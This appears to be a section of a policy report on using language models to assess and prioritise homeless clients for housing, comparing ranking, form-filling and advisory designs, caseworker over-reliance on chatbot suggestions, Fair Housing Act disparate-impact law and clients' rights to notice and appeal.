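Interviewing is the task with the least evidence. In the nearest precedent, which didn't involve language models, Indiana replaced in-person interviews for Medicaid and food benefits with self-service data entry and calls to newly hired call-centre staff. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* uses the case as a warning about automation. Some people might tell a machine things they would hide from a shelter worker, but Chantel Jones's score rose because she trusted a particular person. Until someone runs a trial, it seems safer for a person to ask the questions and a model to take the notes.

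*Designing LLM-Based Support for Homelessness Caseworkers*, by Nelson, Wang and colleagues, reports that staff who do intensive case management picked summaries of case notes as a way to understand their clients better. A summary helps most when a client gets a new caseworker, who is also least able to notice what it left out. Links from each line of the summary to the original note would help with that.

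Checking papers looks more promising, provided the model is allowed to add options but not remove them. Suggesting a building that turns out to be only for veterans wastes an hour of the caseworker's time, but the client may lose a home if the model leaves out a suitable building without flagging it. Matching needs better data than most communities have, since a database may not record which flats are free, what each one requires or exactly what a client's disability is.

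The evidence on ranking comes from the St. Louis studies, which tested consistency much more than accuracy. Pokharel and colleagues (2026) also argue on grounds of fairness that if a model's judgements contradict each other, a person's rank depends on how the software happens to resolve the contradictions. They argue that this matters more when one system ranks everybody, since a caseworker's odd habits affect only her own clients.

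### What agencies actually use

No agency appears to have announced using a language model to rank homeless clients for housing. Most published uses from 2025 and 2026 are pilots that help staff with paperwork.

The most relevant example is in England, where more than 131,000 households were living in temporary accommodation in March 2025. MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), a post by the housing ministry's technology team, describes a three-month test of a tool with nine councils. The tool drafted a housing plan from the assessment conversation, answered questions about a case and found similar cases. Housing officers had to review and approve everything it produced before anyone used it. The team checked the tool for accuracy, bias and accessibility, but the post gives no figures for any of these. The ministry plans to add plan drafting to its transcription tool and make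 it widely available to homelessness teams in 2027.

In Los Angeles, the non-profit Imagine LA launched a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about public benefits, according to Route Fifty's *Los Angeles turns to AI to give public benefits enrollment a boost* (2025). The chatbot doesn't cover who should be housed first. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that staff used it less over the course of a 14-week pilot. Nava, the company that built it, found that some staff forgot about it because they checked benefits only once or twice a month, and others worried that its rules were out of date. It also couldn't list nearby shelters, a limitation for staff who work with homeless clients. Nava has since piloted an assistant that fills in benefit applications, and Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026)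 reports positive early feedback from social workers.

HUD also has a tool, but it reviews grant spending rather than assessing people. It collects the invoice or contract behind every payment a grant recipient makes. HUD tried it on ten recipients and planned to launch it on 30 September 2026, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). Small organisations may struggle to contest its mistakes, so it could still affect homeless people indirectly.

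Sales documents make larger claims. Deloitte's *Intent to Showcase GenAI Solution* (2025), a pitch to the state of California, offers real-time data "in minutes" through mass phone calls and text messages. It also mentions more than 130 AI projects, but that count doesn't show that any of them helped a homeless person. The project it describes in most detail is for the state's transport department.

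News about "AI" in homeless services may also refer to older kinds of prediction. Los Angeles County, for example, uses a statistical model to find people at risk of losing their homes and offers them help. America's Essential Hospitals' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Prevent Homelessness in Los Angeles County* reports that 89% of the roughly 700 clients a year leave the programme with permanent housing. Many of them might have kept their homes anyway. A randomised trial due to report in early 2027 should show how much difference the programme makes.

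Staff may also use chatbots that their agency never chose. Pokharel and colleagues (2025) cite a news report about an AI ban in Victoria, Australia, imposed after a child protection worker used ChatGPT in a court case. A housing agency therefore needs a rule about chatbots even if it doesn't plan to buy any.

### Three designs and one misread sentence

Suppose Walter, the invented client from the first section, sees a caseworker in August. He has had two emergency-room visits and an ambulance ride in the past six months. The caseworker's note ends: "No trouble with police since an officer moved him on from a bench in May." That encounter counts as a fourth contact, so Walter should score 8 on the VI-SPDAT. A model misreads the sentence to mean he has had no contact with the police.

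In the first design, the model ranks people directly from their files. With the St. Louis method and 325 single adults, it would compare Walter with about 130 others and read his note each time. If it occasionally misreads the sentence about the bench, most of the comparisons will be unaffected, but if it misreads it every time, they will all contain the same mistake. Even then, nobody can say how many places he lost, because the bench may have mattered a lot in some comparisons and not at all in others. To correct the mistake, someone has to find the sentence, rerun his comparisons and recalculate the whole list.

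In the second design, the model only fills in the form, and a published rule adds up the points. The draft reads "police contacts: 0", with the caseworker's sentence printed beside it. Walter's total is 7, so the recommendation is rapid re-housing. But anyone who reads the sentence can see the error, change the 0 to a 1 and get the correct total of 8. Software can also check that the quoted sentence is in the notes, which would catch invented evidence but not a misreading.

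This design suits the strengths of language models. According to Digital Government Hub, a team that built an assistant for benefits advisers found the models useful for interpreting text but not ideal for strict formulas such as benefit calculations. Janiszewski and colleagues also got the best results in their medical helpline test when a fixed rule determined the final choice.

Small error rates add up over a form with 34 answers. If a model gets each answer right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a perfect form is 0.98³⁴, or about 50%. At 99.5% it is about 84%. Many errors wouldn't change the total, because several questions can count toward the same point. Even so, staff should check every answer for people who score 7 or 8. Checking only the 7s would push scores up, since nobody would find the 8s that should be lower.

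The choice of rule also affects how much a misreading matters. On the new Los Angeles questionnaire, Walter's ambulance ride already earns him the point, so misreading the sentence about the bench would not change his score.

This design keeps the form's faults. The signs of heart failure in Denise's notes still earn her only one point, however many there are. An agency could let the model alert a nurse to such details without changing Denise's place in the queue. If these details ought to count towards priority, the community can add a question to the form and publish the new points.

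In the third design, the model makes a recommendation and the caseworker decides. She reads: "Suggest rapid re-housing. No recent police contact." She may catch the mistake if she remembers the conversation about the bench, but she may miss it if she is covering for a colleague and has twelve files to finish. The VI-SPDAT was also meant as advice, but in many places its scores came to determine the decision.

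### Would a caseworker catch the error?

The best evidence comes from an experiment on food benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility and related rules. One group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had set these suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

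Suggestions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But wrong suggestions greatly lowered accuracy, even on questions most caseworkers could answer without help. The table covers the 35 questions for which at least some people saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
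| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. If a chatbot is right a share p of the time, caseworkers who use it should score p × (score with a correct suggestion) + (1 − p) × (score with a wrong one). The break-even point is the p at which this equals their score without a suggestion. Even a poor chatbot helps on hard questions, but on easy ones it has to be right about 81% of the time to avoid lowering scores. That figure is rough because there were only four easy questions.

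Nava's real chatbot answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 76% of a smaller set when it had to answer in its own words.

A caseworker who knows a client well is like someone answering an easy question. She would often be right without help, and a wrong suggestion could do the most harm in those cases. The comparison is limited because, unlike a question about food benefits, the question of who should be housed first may have no correct answer.

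The caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. They couldn't tell good advice from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship with its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they said they followed its suggestions about 70% of the time. Telling staff to be more sceptical might therefore make them reject more good suggestions along with the bad ones.

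Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing the exact policy passage behind each answer, but hadn't yet tested whether this improves accuracy. They cite limited evidence that warnings work. For the most consequential questions, such as whether a client is eligible, they think caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all.

If an agency uses a model as an adviser for housing, I'd want two rules. The caseworker should write down her own judgement before she sees the model's. The agency should also regularly slip in invented files for which the model's suggestion is plainly wrong, and count how often staff accept it. If they nearly always do, the model is making the decisions, even if it is officially only an adviser. Managers would also have to tolerate disagreement with the model. In the county that Kuo and colleagues studied, managers discouraged exceptions.

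Advice may not save much time either. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. A real caseworker would also have to spend time typing the question.

### What Los Angeles policymakers wanted

*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* reports interviews with 13 people who shape the city's housing priorities. The researchers showed them a model, built by a team that included some of the same researchers, that places each client in a queue for permanent supportive housing, rapid re-housing or services only. The model is not a language model. In a simulation that assumed staff followed its assignments exactly, about 300 more people (2%) left homelessness than under the old system.

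Nearly all the policymakers were open to using AI in matching, and none liked the idea less by the end of the interview. One opposed it throughout, believing it would sever a human connection. This enthusiasm calls for some caution because the interviewer was an expert in AI matching, the researchers found participants through a contact at the city's homelessness authority, and only two of the 13 had been homeless.

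Most wanted a person to stay involved, but one pointed out that this might not be enough. Case managers are busy, don't know the history of a guideline and tend to follow it, so there is a danger of "a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule". The food-benefits experiment suggests this worry is justified, though it lasted only 45 questions and couldn't show habits forming over months.

They were much less confident in the data. They called the HMIS records "horrible", "messy" and often inaccurate, and some thought that clients or case managers inflated the VI-SPDAT answers. One explained that two clients could both be recorded as disabled and chronically ill when one has a prosthetic leg and asthma and the other has schizophrenia and a serious lung disease. A language model could pick up the difference from case notes, but only if somebody wrote it down. The same policymaker warned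 that clients of small agencies with poor records could fall behind.

Some of the most practical requests did not involve ranking. Four policymakers wanted help working out which homes a client qualifies for, and one of them imagined an alert for missing forms. Such an alert could matter a great deal in a city where people lose flats because they lack an identity document.

Software won't fix every problem they described. One person said that when a politician calls about a particular client, staff have to house that client whatever the score. An agency that logs every override would at least have a record of the call.

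### What discrimination law covers

The Fair Housing Act bans housing discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin. When a language model does triage, it matters a great deal whether the law covers only deliberate discrimination or also *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without a good enough reason.

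If a model ranks an applicant lower when a tester changes only the name, that looks like different treatment because of race. A lawyer could try to argue this, but it would be hard to prove that an agency intended it. Suppose instead that names don't affect the ranking, but the model ranks people higher if they came to hospital by ambulance, and white patients do so more often. Only a disparate-impact claim fits that case well. Most of the VI-SPDAT's suspected racial bias is of this second kind.

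In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. HUD had already set out how such claims work in a 2013 rule. The plaintiff must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. If the defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet that need.

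The federal government has been retreating from this standard. In September 2025, HUD said it would give priority to complaints of intentional discrimination. That December, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its civil rights regulations, according to *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, by the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group. In January 2026, HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact rule (HUD 2026).

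Deleting the rule would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision, but Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that it would leave the courts to interpret the law on their own and make cases more complicated. NFHA (2026), a national fair housing group, reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on 17 September 2026 saying that federal and state civil rights protections, including those for housing, remain enforceable. NFHA described the administration at that point as still moving to eliminate the standard.

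Whether an agency scores people with a published rule or ranks them with a language model could affect such a case. An expert can rescore everyone under a different published rule and show whether the racial gap shrinks, as the Los Angeles team did with its new weights. That comparison is much harder when a language model does the ranking, and the agency can dispute whether the alternative would have worked as well. The same comparison could also help an agency defend itself, which gives it a reason to prefer the published rule.

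### Notice, explanation and appeal

A right to sue over discrimination is little use to someone who doesn't know a model ranked them. Los Angeles told its case managers not to volunteer the VI-SPDAT score, and Allegheny County doesn't let applicants opt out of its prediction model. Even if an agency wanted to be open, what it could tell Walter would depend on which of the three designs it used.

| Design | What the agency could show him | What he could challenge |
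|---|---|---|
| Model ranks | His place, and reasons that may leave out what mattered | Facts in his file, without knowing what difference they made |
| Model fills in the form | His answers, his points and the sentence behind each answer | A particular answer, followed by a new total |
| Model advises | The caseworker's reasons and the suggestion she saw | The caseworker's decision |

Before the interview, the agency should give clients a notice that explains in plain words what the model does, because that is when they decide what to disclose. A caseworker could then read the completed form back to the client, which would help people who can't read it or have nowhere safe to keep it. If the agency uses a model to explain the result, the explanation should be based on the stored answers and points, and staff should be able to see the explanation the client received.

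The Los Angeles policymakers disagreed about how much to reveal. One thought people would be less willing to engage with the government if they knew help would take ten years. Another feared that a client who expected a home soon might stop seeing their mental health worker. A third had mixed feelings but admitted that, if homeless, they would want to know. These concerns are reasons to be careful with estimated waiting times, which can easily turn out wrong, but not good reasons to hide someone's own answers from them.

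Someone other than the original caseworker should review each appeal and reach a view from the file before seeing the model's output. Otherwise the same wrong suggestion can mislead both of them. Appeals also need to be decided quickly. If Walter proves after a month that his contact with the officer at the bench should have counted, his score rises to 8, but the flat that was vacant in August already has a tenant. The agency would have to decide in advance whether he goes first for the next one.
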